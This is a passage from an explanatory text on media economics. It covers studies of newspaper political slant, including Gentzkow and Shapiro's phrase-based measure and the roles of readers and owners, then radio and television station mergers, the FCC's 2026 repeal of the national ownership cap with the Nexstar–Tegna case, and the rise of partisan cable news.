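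Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, isolated the effect of advertising more successfully. Nineteenth-century papers were more likely to be independent where advertising revenue was higher. Advertisers might simply have preferred independent papers, so Petrova also used local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which affected advertising rates for reasons other than a paper's politics, and the relationship held. New papers were also more likely to start as independents where rates were higher. This is good evidence that advertising contributed to the change, though not that it was the main cause.

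Some historians of journalism give more weight to professional norms, especially the ideal of impartial reporting. Formal norms probably did not begin the change, because independent papers already had more than half of big-city circulation in 1880, and the American Society of Newspaper Editors did not adopt its first code of ethics until 1923. Norms may still help explain why papers continued to avoid open partisanship after their local rivals closed.

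Papers became independent before those closures, while competition was increasing. Between 1870 and 1920, the share of large cities with three or more dailies rose from 31% to 55%. The number of American newspapers peaked in 1909, according to Lebovic's *Anti-Monopoly in the Media Industries*, and one-newspaper towns became more common as it fell. By about 2001, newspapers had an average operating margin above 22%, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. An owner with such profits and no local rival could afford to lose some readers for a political cause. If slant still followed readers in these markets, owners were not forced to follow them.

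### Turning phrases into a slant score

Gentzkow and Shapiro needed a measure of slant that they could apply to hundreds of newspapers without reading them all. They started with the 2005 *Congressional Record*, which prints the speeches of members of Congress. Republicans called the federal tax on inherited estates the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers differed in the same way. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax," compared with 1.3 times as often in the *Washington Times*, which most people consider more conservative.

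To find more such phrases, they counted every two- and three-word phrase in the speeches and dropped those that were too rare or too common in newspapers to be useful. They ranked the rest by a statistic that is large when a phrase is both frequent and much more popular with one party. If Republicans use a phrase *R* times and Democrats use it *D* times, and *R′* and *D′* are their uses of all other phrases of the same length, the statistic is

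χ² = (*RD′* − *DR′*)² / [(*R* + *D*)(*R* + *R′*)(*D* + *D′*)(*R′* + *D′*)]

A simple ratio of *R* to *D* would have favoured phrases that one party used once and the other never. The economists kept the top 500 phrases of each length. Many were deliberate political choices. In a 2005 memo, for example, a Republican consultant told candidates to call President Bush's proposed Social Security accounts "personal" and never "private." "Personal accounts" is among the most Republican phrases, and "private accounts" is among the most Democratic.

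Two regressions, which fit straight lines to data, turn these 1,000 phrases into a score. The first uses members of Congress. For each phrase *p*, it fits

*f*ₚ = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ*y*

where *f*ₚ is the phrase's share of a member's uses of all 1,000 phrases, and *y* is Bush's share of the two-party vote in the member's district or state in 2004. The slope *b*ₚ is positive for phrases that members from Republican areas use more. The second regression works backward from a newspaper's phrases to the value of *y* that fits them best:

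*ŷ* = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²

Suppose there were only two phrases, and "death tax" made up a share 0.1 + 0.8*y* of a member's uses and "estate tax" the other 0.9 − 0.8*y*, where *y* is Bush's share of the vote among the member's constituents. A newspaper that chooses "death tax" 40% of the time then scores (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.64 + 0.64), or 0.375. Its language matches that of a member whose constituents gave Bush 37.5% of the vote.

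The economists calculated scores for 433 dailies with 74% of the country's daily circulation. They excluded Associated Press stories and, where they could, opinion pieces. They checked seven phrases and found that 71% of the uses were in the papers' own news stories and 22% were definitely or possibly in opinion pieces. About half the uses of "death tax" were in opinion pieces.

The score contains a lot of noise. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, it had a correlation of 0.61 with the Bush vote in the members' constituencies. The square of 0.61 is 0.37, so about 37% of the variation in scores reflects ideology and 63% is noise. Nobody can observe a newspaper's true ideology in the same way, so the economists suggest 63% as a benchmark for newspapers too. Newspapers' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings by users of Mondo Times, a media directory website.

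Some errors come from counting words without regard to subject. The *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often printed "African American," a phrase associated with liberal members of Congress. The economists dropped it from the study. Phrase counts can also miss slant by omission. A paper that ignored a scandal, as some Republican papers ignored Teapot Dome, could still have an average language score. *Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder 2015) distinguishes phrase counts from measures of how heavily an outlet covers particular topics, such as one party's scandals.

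### Whether slant affected sales

To learn whether readers wanted like-minded news, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared a newspaper's sales in different zip codes, the areas used for American postal addresses. In their model, a household in zip code *z* values paper *n* at

*u* = *ū* − γ(*yₙ* − *ideal_z*)² + *ε*, with *ideal_z* = α + β*r_z*

Here *yₙ* is the newspaper's slant and *ideal_z* is the slant that people in the zip code prefer. The term *ū* covers the rest of the paper's appeal in that area, and *ε* is the household's own taste. The ideal depends on *r_z*, the share of local political donations that went to Republicans. If β is positive, more Republican areas want more conservative news. If γ is also positive, readers dislike a gap between the paper's slant and their area's ideal, and doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The household reads the paper if *u* is at least zero. Unlike Mullainathan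 and Shleifer's readers, these households don't dislike slant as such.

A Republican town may have both a conservative newspaper and high readership for unrelated reasons. The economists therefore compared zip codes within the same market, accounting for income, education, race and other differences between areas. They used data on 290 papers and 16,043 paper and zip code pairs. Conservative papers sold relatively better in Republican zip codes and liberal papers in Democratic ones.

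For two papers whose scores differ by 0.04, about one standard deviation, the estimates imply that each 10-point rise in the Republican share of donations raises the odds of a household reading the more conservative paper, relative to the other, by about 10%. In 1924, a 10-point rise in the Republican vote raised the relative circulation of Republican papers by a similar amount, although the two studies measure both politics and slant differently.

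Noise in the slant score makes this effect look smaller than it is, so Gentzkow and Shapiro corrected for it by using the vote in each paper's home market to predict its slant. The estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.6. If 63% of the variation in scores is noise, the factor should be 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7, so the result supports their benchmark. Their assumption that newspapers had little influence on which zip codes were Republican is weaker, because they had no separate test of it for zip codes within a market.

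They then calculated the most profitable slant for each newspaper, assuming that it earned the same margin on every copy and so would profit most by selling as many as possible. The average of these slants was 0.460, and the newspapers' actual average was 0.473, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the most profitable slant, a gap of this size would cost a newspaper only about 2% of its variable profit (revenue minus the costs that rise with circulation).

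Moving one standard deviation from the most profitable position would reduce a newspaper's variable profit by about 18%. The estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true loss could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 40%.

The small average gap is evidence against the popular claims that American newspapers as a whole were far more liberal, or far more conservative, than their readers wanted. It does not show that each paper chose the most profitable slant, because papers too far left for their towns and papers too far right for theirs would cancel out in the average.

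### Readers, owners, politicians and reporters

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared slant with the 2004 presidential vote for 429 newspapers with a definable local market. Where Bush's share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher, the local paper's slant score was 0.015 higher. Papers in two towns that gave Bush 30% and 70% of the vote would therefore score about 0.06 apart. Their language would differ only as much as that of two members of Congress whose constituencies were 6 points apart in the vote. Papers adjusted to their towns, but their slant varied much less than their readers' opinions did.

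Newspapers may also have influenced the vote. To check, the economists used church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how a town votes but is unlikely to have changed because of its newspaper's political slant. This method gives almost the same relationship between slant and the vote, 0.016 for every 10 points, though with a larger margin of error. Some doubt remains because several of the most Republican phrases on the list concern embryonic stem cells and "human life," which a paper in a religious town might cover more often for reasons other than party politics.

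The relationship also holds among papers with the same owner, so it does not arise merely because conservative owners buy papers in conservative towns.

Owners seemed to matter little. The slant scores of papers with the same owner had a correlation of 0.29, but chains tend to buy papers in the same region. After the economists accounted for each paper's state and local vote, the correlation fell to 0.09, which could be due to chance. Their preferred estimate is that readers' politics explain 22% of the variation in slant within states and owners explain 4%. The owners' share could be anywhere from zero to about 13%, but the data rule out owners mattering as much as readers. Slant also had no clear relationship with political donations by newspaper companies or their executives. After three important changes of ownership between 2000 and 2005, there was no clear sign that the papers' slant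 moved toward that of their new owners' other papers.

This test detects an owner's influence only through what that owner's papers have in common. If the owner of a single paper pushes it to the right, the effect is counted as unexplained variation. The same is true if a chain owner interferes at only one paper. The 4% is an estimate of how far chains impose a shared slant, and a low figure doesn't rule out owners who strongly influence individual papers.

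Gentzkow and Shapiro also tested whether politicians influenced newspapers, since a paper might slant right to please a Republican governor rather than Republican readers. Once they accounted for readers' politics, papers in states with Republican governors were slightly further left than those in other states, but the difference could be due to chance. The party of local members of the House of Representatives made no clear difference either.

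Their argument about reporters is partly a calculation. If local journalists naturally wrote one standard deviation to the left of what readers want, the earlier estimate implies that a publisher would raise variable profit by 18% by hiring people willing to write for those readers. Journalists' pay is roughly 10% of variable profit, so the replacements would have to cost 180% more than local staff to cancel the gain. That seems unlikely, because journalists often move between regions. However, the 18% figure is imprecise. If the true gain were 5%, replacements who cost 50% more would cancel it.

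The economists have more direct evidence from newspapers with bureaus in Washington, whose reporters usually live there rather than among their papers' readers. The slant of these bureaus' stories followed the politics of the home market about as closely as the slant of the papers as a whole did. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise simply because local people wrote local papers, though the test is limited because many papers had no Washington bureau.

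### Do readers drive slant?

Marginal Revolution's *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006) quotes Shapiro's own summary that papers appeared to target their slant to customers' demand. NBER's *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* (2007), a short account for a general audience, reported that readers, not owners, play the most central role in driving slant. The Economist's 2008 column *A Biased Market* stated that ownership explained "virtually none" of the slant and concluded that competition allows different points of view to appear.

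Much of the 78% left unexplained may be measurement error, which no real influence could explain, so the 22% figure may still support the claim that readers drive slant. The table applies the 63% benchmark to the variation within states.

| Source of variation | Share of variation in scores | Share after removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' politics | 22% | 60% |
| Owners | 4% | 10% |
| Other, unexplained | 11% | 30% |
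| Noise | 63% | – |

By this estimate, readers account for more than half of the real differences in slant between papers in the same state. The result depends on the benchmark, which comes from members of Congress and may not suit newspapers. If noise made up only 50% of the variation, readers would account for about 45% of the real differences, slightly less than the unexplained part. In either case, readers' politics are the largest cause Gentzkow and Shapiro identified, but a substantial part of slant may come from factors they did not measure, such as individual owners and editors.

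The Economist's conclusion about competition doesn't follow from the study. Only a handful of the papers had a rival in the same city, and the model leaves out competition by assuming that households judge each paper separately and that publishers don't react to one another. The papers differed in slant because their towns differed, which would happen even if every paper had a permanent local monopoly. The abstract of Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 draft mentions evidence on newspaper competition, but the published article leaves the effect of local competition on diversity to future research.

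The diversity in these data is therefore between towns. People in Republican towns got somewhat different news from people in Democratic towns, but each town had only one local daily.

This distinction also matters for ownership rules. If one company bought a paper in each of the two towns, the estimates suggest that it would largely keep each paper's slant, because that slant sells. They do not show what would happen if it bought two rivals in the same town. In the simulations for 1924, common ownership of rivals reduced diversity. The findings are more relevant to limits on owning outlets in many cities, such as the national television cap that the FCC has voted to repeal. Even there, they may not apply to other media. *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that television stations moved to the right and lost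 viewers after the Sinclair Broadcast Group acquired them.

### Subjects on which owners have a stake

A score based on a year of coverage across many topics can hide an owner's influence on one of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge this and cite *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000), which examined coverage of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. One part of the Act loosened the limits on owning television stations. Newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the change covered it more favourably than other papers.

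In *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, Snider and Page reached a similar conclusion about another part of the Act, which gave television broadcasters free use of spectrum worth $11 billion to $70 billion. They found that owners' economic interests affected news coverage, despite the newsroom norm of keeping the two separate. They advise caution in generalising, because media owners rarely have so much money at stake.

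These results are compatible with the finding that papers generally cater to readers. Few people choose a newspaper for its coverage of spectrum policy, so an owner loses almost no sales by slanting it, but slanting coverage of abortion or taxes could drive away some readers. Readers' preferences restrain owners most on subjects that readers care about, which may not include every subject that is important to the public.

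Alternatives in the local market may also restrain owners. *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict* finds that papers with a common owner tend to cover conflicts alike, but less so where their local markets offer more diverse hard news. In countries with a free press, market pressure has more influence on coverage and common ownership has less. Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that their results may not apply to countries with different institutions, citing Silvio Berlusconi's influence over Italian media.

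### Cities that still had two papers

Chiang studied whether a second newspaper takes a different political position from the first, which data on monopoly newspapers could not show. In her model, as in Hotelling's with fixed prices, papers try to attract as many readers as possible. Unlike in Hotelling's, people may stop reading local papers if none is close enough to their views.

Suppose 100 readers are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody reads a paper more than 20 points away. Two papers at 50 would share the 40 readers between 30 and 70. If the papers were at 30 and 70, each would have 40 readers to itself. Rivals can therefore have a reason to differ even when they don't compete on price. If readers had no appealing alternative to a local paper, both papers would move back to the middle, as in Hotelling's model.

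Chiang tested this with large national surveys from 2000 and 2004, which recorded people's political views and the newspaper they had read most in the past week. In markets with one paper, people far from the local political middle were about 4% less likely to read it. The gap was smaller in markets with more papers, which is what the model predicts when papers take different positions. In Boston, for example, the *Herald* had relatively more conservative readers than the *Globe*.

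Cities with several papers might have more people at the political extremes who are keen on news, so Chiang looked at markets where the number of papers changed between 2000 and 2004, and found a similar effect. The pattern also held when she used the number of professional sports teams in a market, which increases demand for newspapers but should not make strong liberals or conservatives especially interested in them. In the 2004 survey, additional papers raised readership at the extremes among people who followed campaign news in the paper but not among those who ignored it, which suggests that politics attracted them rather than better sports pages. People at the extremes were also less inclined to look for political news online where more local papers were available.

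The effect was small. Chiang estimates that a market would need about six papers to close the gap in readership between people at the extremes and those in the middle. Her evidence is indirect because she inferred papers' positions from who read them rather than measuring their content.

She also counted papers, not owners. Some cities in her data had two papers that shared an owner, or shared printing and distribution, and she treated these like any other competing pair. Her results therefore don't show whether rivalry between owners produced the differences, or whether a single owner would have separated the papers in the same way, as Steiner's argument predicts. The evidence on changes over time covers only 12 cities, of which ten went down to a single paper and two gained a second. It mainly shows that when a city loses a paper, people far from the local middle become less likely to read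 a local paper at all.

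## Radio and television station mergers in the United States

A radio or television station that changes hands normally stays on the air, so a merger reduces the number of owners without reducing the number of outlets. Broadcasting therefore offers many cases of two rival outlets surviving under one owner, which Chiang's count of newspapers could not isolate. Radio companies that bought competing stations after 1996 made those stations less alike, but there is little sign that listeners had more variety overall. In local television news, the effect of a purchase depended on the buyer.

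### Radio formats after 1996

Before the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a company could own at most three or four commercial radio stations in one market. The Act raised the limit to between five and eight, depending on the size of the market, and abolished the national limit of 20 AM and 20 FM stations. The FCC approved the transfer of almost 4,000 stations in 1996 alone.

Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, counted radio formats, such as country, classical and top 40, in 243 markets in 1993 and 1997. The average number of owners per market fell from 18.6 to 14.9, while the average number of formats rose from 11.5 to 14.8. But formats increased everywhere, including in markets with few mergers. To estimate the effect of mergers, Berry and Waldfogel used the fact that the 1996 Telecommunications Act allowed more consolidation in larger markets.

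| Stations received in the market, 1993 | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

The largest markets lost the most owners and gained the fewest stations, but they gained the most formats. In the economists' main estimate, losing an owner to consolidation added 0.15 formats to a market. The average market lost 3.7 owners, so mergers would account for about 0.6 of the 3.4 formats it gained.

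Even that modest figure may overstate the effect of consolidation, because large markets may have been gaining formats faster for other reasons. When Berry and Waldfogel subtracted earlier trends, using the 158 markets for which they also had 1989 data, the effect on the total number of formats fell to almost exactly zero. The number of formats per station still rose with consolidation. A company with several stations therefore spread them across more formats than separate owners would have, but consolidation also held back the launch of new stations.

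The economists use examples based on Hotelling's line to show that theory allows either result. If two rival stations are both at 50 on a scale of musical taste from 0 to 100, a company that buys them can reach more listeners by moving them to 25 and 75. Steiner expected a single owner to do this. If three stations are at 20, 50 and 80, a company that owns all of them may do better by closing the middle one. And if the gap in the middle would attract a newcomer, the company can discourage entry by moving its two remaining stations inward, to 29 and 71.

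Owners' actual choices looked most like the last case. Among pairs of stations with the same owner, only 5.0% of those in the same market had identical formats, compared with 8.4% of those in different markets. But 27.7% of the same-market pairs had similar formats, meaning formats that shared some of their 30 most-played songs, compared with 22.0% of the different-market pairs and 17.6% of pairs of unrelated stations. Companies avoided competing directly with themselves but kept their local stations' formats similar, perhaps to leave no room for newcomers. Savings from selling advertising jointly for similar stations could produce the same pattern.

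Format counts also depend on how stations are classified. Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, notes that the FCC used a different classification and found that formats increased less in large markets after the Act, the opposite of Berry and Waldfogel's result. Sweeting instead compared playlists, using electronic monitoring of 1,094 music stations between 1998 and 2001. The main analysis followed 688 pairs of stations in the same market and format. Among these pairs there were 46 changes between separate and common ownership, 31 of them mergers.

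One of Sweeting's measures treats each playlist as a list of numbers, with one number for the share of airtime given to each artist. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two stations, the distance between them is

*d* = (2/π) arccos[*a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|)]

The distance is 0 if the stations play the same artists in the same proportions and 1 if they have no artist in common. If one station splits its time equally between two artists and the other plays only the first, the distance is 0.5. A simpler measure is the share of one station's songs that are by artists the other station never plays.

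After a merger, this share rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 55% for separately owned pairs. The rise came within six months, with no such trend beforehand, which suggests that the merger caused it. But Sweeting had no equivalent of Berry and Waldfogel's size bands to rule out other causes.

However, at least one of the two merged stations became more like a remaining competitor. The share of its playlist that went to artists the competitor also played rose by about 6 percentage points, although this estimate is less certain. The number of different artists played across the whole format did not change significantly. The merged stations' combined audience grew by about 3% as they drew listeners from competitors, and the format's total audience stayed the same.

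In one exception, the number of artists rose by 7% when a merger gave a single company all the monitored stations in a format. This fits Steiner's argument, which is about an owner with no competitors. Most mergers leave some competitors, and taking their listeners can be more profitable than serving people whom no station serves yet.

Sweeting's data recorded songs, not talk, and a town that gains a jazz station does not gain a wider range of political opinion. But the commercial incentive to keep one's own outlets from competing with each other also applies to news. A news owner may also have political reasons to prefer one version of the news, and may save money by producing it once for many stations. These motives are weak or absent in music. Music stations save little by playing the same songs, because they pay a fixed share of their revenue for the right to play anything in a licensing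 organisation's catalogue.

### What three television companies did with the stations they bought

The United States has 210 local television markets, each usually covering one or two cities and their surroundings. The main stations carry national programmes from ABC, CBS, Fox or NBC and add their own local newscasts. Three companies, Nexstar, Sinclair and Gray, control 40% of the stations that produce local news, according to *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have studied Sinclair the most, because of its conservative reputation and its "must-run" segments, which it produces centrally and requires its stations to air.

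In an earlier study, from 2019, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain examined Sinclair's purchase of the Bonten Media Group in September 2017. Ten of Bonten's 14 stations, in seven markets, had their own newscasts. The researchers collected transcripts of weekday newscasts from 743 stations between June and December, split them into 7.4 million segments and used a statistical model to sort the segments by topic. They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare the former Bonten stations with other stations in the same markets, which had the same events to cover, such as hurricanes and political scandals in Washington.

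After the purchase, the share of airtime for national politics rose by about three percentage points, or nearly a minute in a half-hour programme. This was a 25% increase relative to the average station. The share for local politics fell by about 1.5 points.

Martin and McCrain measured slant by adapting Gentzkow and Shapiro's method, matching the language of segments on national politics to that of members of Congress. Bonten's stations had been slightly to the left of their local competitors. Under Sinclair they moved right by 0.023 on a standard scale of congressional ideology. That shift is small relative to the differences within Congress, but it equals about one standard deviation among local stations, which differ little from one another. A second score, based on the language of Fox News and MSNBC, gave similar results.

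After the change, the newscasts lost about 600 households relative to their competitors, out of a typical audience of 25,000. This loss is too small to distinguish from no change, so Stanford's summary of the study was too definite in reporting that the stations lost viewers. The data rule out a gain of more than about 700 households, but they cover only the first few months, and viewers may have responded later. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than competitors in the same market, but they may have been less popular before Sinclair bought them.

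Sinclair's motive is harder to establish. Its new stations increased their coverage of scandals around President Trump about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, which would be an odd choice for an owner interested only in helping Republicans. They did not add crime stories, which might have suited a conservative agenda but require local reporters. Both facts suggest that Sinclair wanted to save money by using the same material everywhere. But a left-leaning segment would have cost no more to share, so savings don't explain why the coverage moved right. Catering to viewers is also an unlikely explanation, because Sinclair's stations were not concentrated in Republican markets and the change attracted no additional viewers. The shift to the right probably reflects the company's own politics.

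The 2024 study covers 216 acquisitions by all three companies, a broader basis for judging mergers than ten newsrooms bought by one company. Martin and colleagues counted how often newscasts from 2013 to 2019 mentioned places and politicians in their own market. They compared each acquired station, before and after its purchase, with other stations in the same market in the same month.

| Buyer | Acquisitions | Mentions of local places | Mentions of mayors | Advertising time in local news |
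|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | 63 | About 10% lower | About 33% lower | 6% higher |
| Nexstar | 78 | About 8% higher | About 35% higher | 4% higher |
| Gray | 75 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Sinclair's effect on local coverage grew with time. In the comparison that includes other markets, mentions of local places were about 25% lower by the third year. Coverage had shown no such trend before the purchases, which makes it less likely that Sinclair chose stations whose local coverage was already declining.

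Sinclair cut local coverage and Nexstar added to it. These changes roughly cancel out, so an average across the three companies would have suggested that ownership hardly matters to local coverage. Large owners can save similar amounts on production, but Nexstar evidently saw more profit in local news than Sinclair did. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that a large group can afford to invest more in a newsroom and can earn more from that investment when it negotiates with national advertisers. The study did not measure slant, so the evidence for a political shift after a purchase still comes from Sinclair.

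### Why weak audience response gives owners freedom

An owner who changes a newscast for reasons of cost or politics risks losing viewers, and with them advertising revenue. Suppose that a newscast earns *R* from advertising and that a change drives away a share *L* of its audience. If the change saves *S* in production costs and its political effect is worth *V* to the owner, it is worth making when

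*S* + *V* > *L* × *R*

In the 2024 study, the average half-hour of local news carried about $8,250 of advertising. Sinclair's 2017 purchase reduced viewership by an estimated 2.5%, which would cost about $200 per half-hour if revenue falls in proportion to the audience. An owner who saves more than that by using shared segments would profit even with no interest in politics. If there were no savings, an owner could still shift a programme's slant for about $200 per half-hour broadcast.

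The larger study also found that viewers responded little to the changes. Ratings did not fall after Sinclair's purchases, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 2.7%. Nexstar's additional local coverage raised ratings slightly at most, and that result depended on how the researchers defined the sample. When viewers respond so little, an owner has much less to gain from serving them better or to lose from serving them worse, so coverage decisions depend more on the owner's strategy.

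Viewers may stay because they choose a channel for its entertainment, weather or sport and watch whatever news comes with it. They may also not notice any change, since a sale usually leaves the channel and its presenters in place. Or some viewers may leave while others replace them. Martin and colleagues found no sign of this in Sinclair's ratings by age or sex, but a change in slant would be more likely to alter the audience's mix of party supporters, which those ratings don't measure.

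These results seem to conflict with the evidence from newspapers in 2005, where owners explained only about 4% of the variation in slant. One reason may be that an unpopular slant hurts a newspaper more than a television station, because readers who dislike a paper's politics have to keep paying for it, while television viewers can ignore the politics and wait for the weather forecast. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated, with a wide margin of error, that a newspaper would lose 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation from its most profitable slant. Sinclair moved its new stations by about one standard deviation and lost perhaps 2.5% of their viewers. However, the two scales are not equivalent, and the television figure covers only a few months.

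The studies also tested for owners' influence in different ways. Gentzkow and Shapiro's figure is an average over many chains, so a few could have imposed their politics without changing it much. Martin and McCrain studied a company with a reputation for doing so, comparing the same stations before and after a sale. Their result is stronger evidence about that company but weaker evidence about owners in general.

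The two sets of data are also twelve years apart. The FCC has since dropped a rule that required each station to keep a studio in the area it served, which made central production easier. National political news may also have become more useful to local audiences, as voters increasingly judge local candidates by their party. If so, Sinclair's viewers may have minded losing local coverage less than newspaper readers would have in 2005. The studies can't separate these explanations, but their findings are compatible if newspaper readers restrained most owners in 2005 and television viewers did not restrain Sinclair in 2017.

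### Similar stations in different towns, rivals in the same town

Central production mainly reduces differences between towns. Suppose ten towns each have four stations, and every station makes its own newscast, for a total of 40. If a company buys one station in each town and airs the same newscast on all ten, the total falls to 31, but every town still has four different newscasts. If the company buys all four stations in one town and airs the same newscast on them, the total falls only to 37, but that town has just one newscast.

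National reach limits restrict the first kind of purchase, and local ownership limits restrict the second. During the 2024 study period, FCC rules generally prevented a company from controlling more than one of a market's four most-watched stations, so most viewers still had several alternatives to a station that was sold.

Martin and colleagues also used surveys to test whether people in affected markets knew less about their representative in Congress after a purchase, and found no clear change. This may be because a purchase changes the coverage of only one station. Television does matter for such knowledge, since people knew more about their representative where the television market and the congressional district matched well, which gives every station in the market a reason to cover that politician. The researchers conclude that rules preserving competition within markets are important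 even when a few companies dominate nationally. Their evidence for this is indirect, because their data contain few cases in which one company controlled several leading stations in a town.

A company that buys one station per town could even widen the range of political viewpoints available there. If three stations sound alike and a new owner moves the fourth to the right, viewers have a new choice. But Bonten's stations had started slightly to the left of their competitors, so some towns may have lost one minority position and gained another. Martin and McCrain's results imply less variety among Sinclair's own stations. But Martin and McCrain did not report how the range of slants within each market changed, so it is unclear whether the typical viewer had more or fewer positions to choose from.

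Having several station owners in a town also does less for people who watch only one station. The economist Andrea Prat compares two markets in which three outlets each have a third of the audience. In one, everyone divides their time equally among the three outlets and can check each one's claims against the others'. In the other, each person uses only one outlet, so each owner controls all the news that a third of the audience gets. Market shares, which ownership rules usually rely on, are the same in both markets. If few viewers switch stations after a sale, local rivals do more to preserve the range of viewpoints available in a town than the range its residents see.

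### Ownership rules and large mergers in late 2026

The repeal of the limit on television owners' national reach takes effect in January 2027. *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) recounts that Congress set the limit at 39% of households in 2004 to prevent monopolies and ensure viewpoint diversity. After the repeal, the FCC will review larger deals one at a time and judge each by its effect on localism, competition and viewpoint diversity. The agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites radio as a precedent and describes the FCC's experience without a national radio limit as positive.

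Radio is weak evidence for whether national ownership makes local television stations more alike. Sweeting reports that national ownership made music stations in different towns only slightly more alike, and that the successful stations in the sample kept local programming. But television owners can save money by replacing reporters in many towns with shared news segments, and music stations have no such saving.

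Officials disagree about whether the FCC may repeal the 39% limit. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, relies on a 2002 decision about an earlier limit of 35%, in which an appeals court held that Congress's figure "determined only the starting point" for later changes. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, replies that the decision came before Congress set the present figure in 2004. The 2004 law also exempted rules on the limit from the FCC's regular ownership reviews. Either side can cite this exemption, because Congress may have meant to put the limit beyond the agency's reach or only to excuse the agency from reviewing it on a schedule. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he is sceptical that the FCC can act alone, according to Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026).

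Case-by-case review also gives the government more influence over owners. A company that wants a merger approved has a reason to avoid offending the officials who will judge it against a broad standard of public interest. Under a fixed limit, it gains nothing by pleasing them unless it hopes for a waiver. Representative Doris Matsui, a Democrat, objected that the change would increase the Trump administration's power over who controls the news. Roll Call reports that Carr has suggested using the public-interest standard to review the licences of broadcasters whose programmes the administration finds objectionable. He defends the new approach by saying that a merger above 39% may be good or bad, and that the companies should have a chance to make their case.

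The largest pending merger is Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another owner of local stations. The FCC waived the national limit to approve it in March 2026. In July, an appeals court in Washington dismissed challenges to that approval (Jacobson, 2026, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*).

A separate antitrust suit by the satellite broadcaster DirecTV and a group of states has had more success. A federal court in California has barred Nexstar and Tegna from integrating further while the case continues. In August, the judge ruled that Nexstar executives could not sit on Tegna's board and criticised the companies for not disclosing that three already did (Law360, *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*). The Ninth Circuit appeals court held a hearing on the injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA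 Merger Appeal*, 2026). The trial is due to begin in early July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

The stations Nexstar bought in the 2010s increased their local coverage, which gives some reason to doubt that the merger would reduce it. But Nexstar made those purchases, including that of a large group, Media General, in 2017, while rules limited both its national reach and its holdings in each town. The FCC's vote on the local limits, due on 17 December 2026, could therefore matter more to viewers in any one town than the end of the national limit. A company with two of a town's four main newsrooms could save money by airing one newscast on both stations, and the studies of Sinclair and Nexstar give little reason to expect many viewers to leave.

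## American cable news since 1996

From 1980 until 1996, CNN was the only major general news channel on American cable. Fox News and MSNBC then entered a national market with enough Republicans and enough Democrats for each group to support a channel. The range of viewpoints widened, but mostly a decade or more after the two channels launched. Few regular viewers of partisan channels watch both sides.

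### From one channel to three

Cable systems could carry a limited number of channels in 1996. To make room for Fox News, each system owned by TCI, a large operator, dropped one channel, which could be any of up to 12 depending on the system. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) report in their economic study *Bias in Cable News* that by 2002 the vast majority of cable subscribers could watch both Fox News and MSNBC.

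Fox News quickly gained a reputation for leaning right. MSNBC, a joint venture of NBC and Microsoft, had no obvious slant for its first ten years and hired hosts from across the political spectrum. Around 2006 it began to offer more liberal programmes, and in 2010 it adopted the slogan "Lean Forward."

Martin and Yurukoglu measured the channels' slant from 1998 to 2012 by comparing phrases in their transcripts with those used by members of Congress, as Gentzkow and Shapiro had done for newspapers. Fox was always more conservative than CNN and MSNBC, but the differences were small in the early years. MSNBC stayed close to CNN, usually slightly to its right, and then moved to its left in the mid-2000s. The gap between MSNBC and CNN remained much smaller than the gap between CNN and Fox, which grew as Fox moved further right.

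These scores probably understate the differences. If a host plays a clip of an opponent's speech to mock it, the transcript contains the opponent's phrases. Stories without party politics, such as the disappearance of an American student in Aruba, also make the channels sound more alike. A second measure, based on how much airtime each channel gave to elected officials from each party, showed a similar pattern.

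The number of competitors can't explain when the channels moved apart, because it stayed at three. MSNBC duplicated CNN's position for ten years before moving away from it. Fox's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008, which may have convinced MSNBC's managers that a partisan channel could succeed, but Martin and Yurukoglu did not test why MSNBC changed.

### Channel numbers as a source of chance

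People who watch Fox News vote Republican more often than other people, but many of them would do so anyway. To separate Fox's influence from its viewers' existing politics, Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's position in local cable lineups, which changed how much people watched for reasons unrelated to politics.

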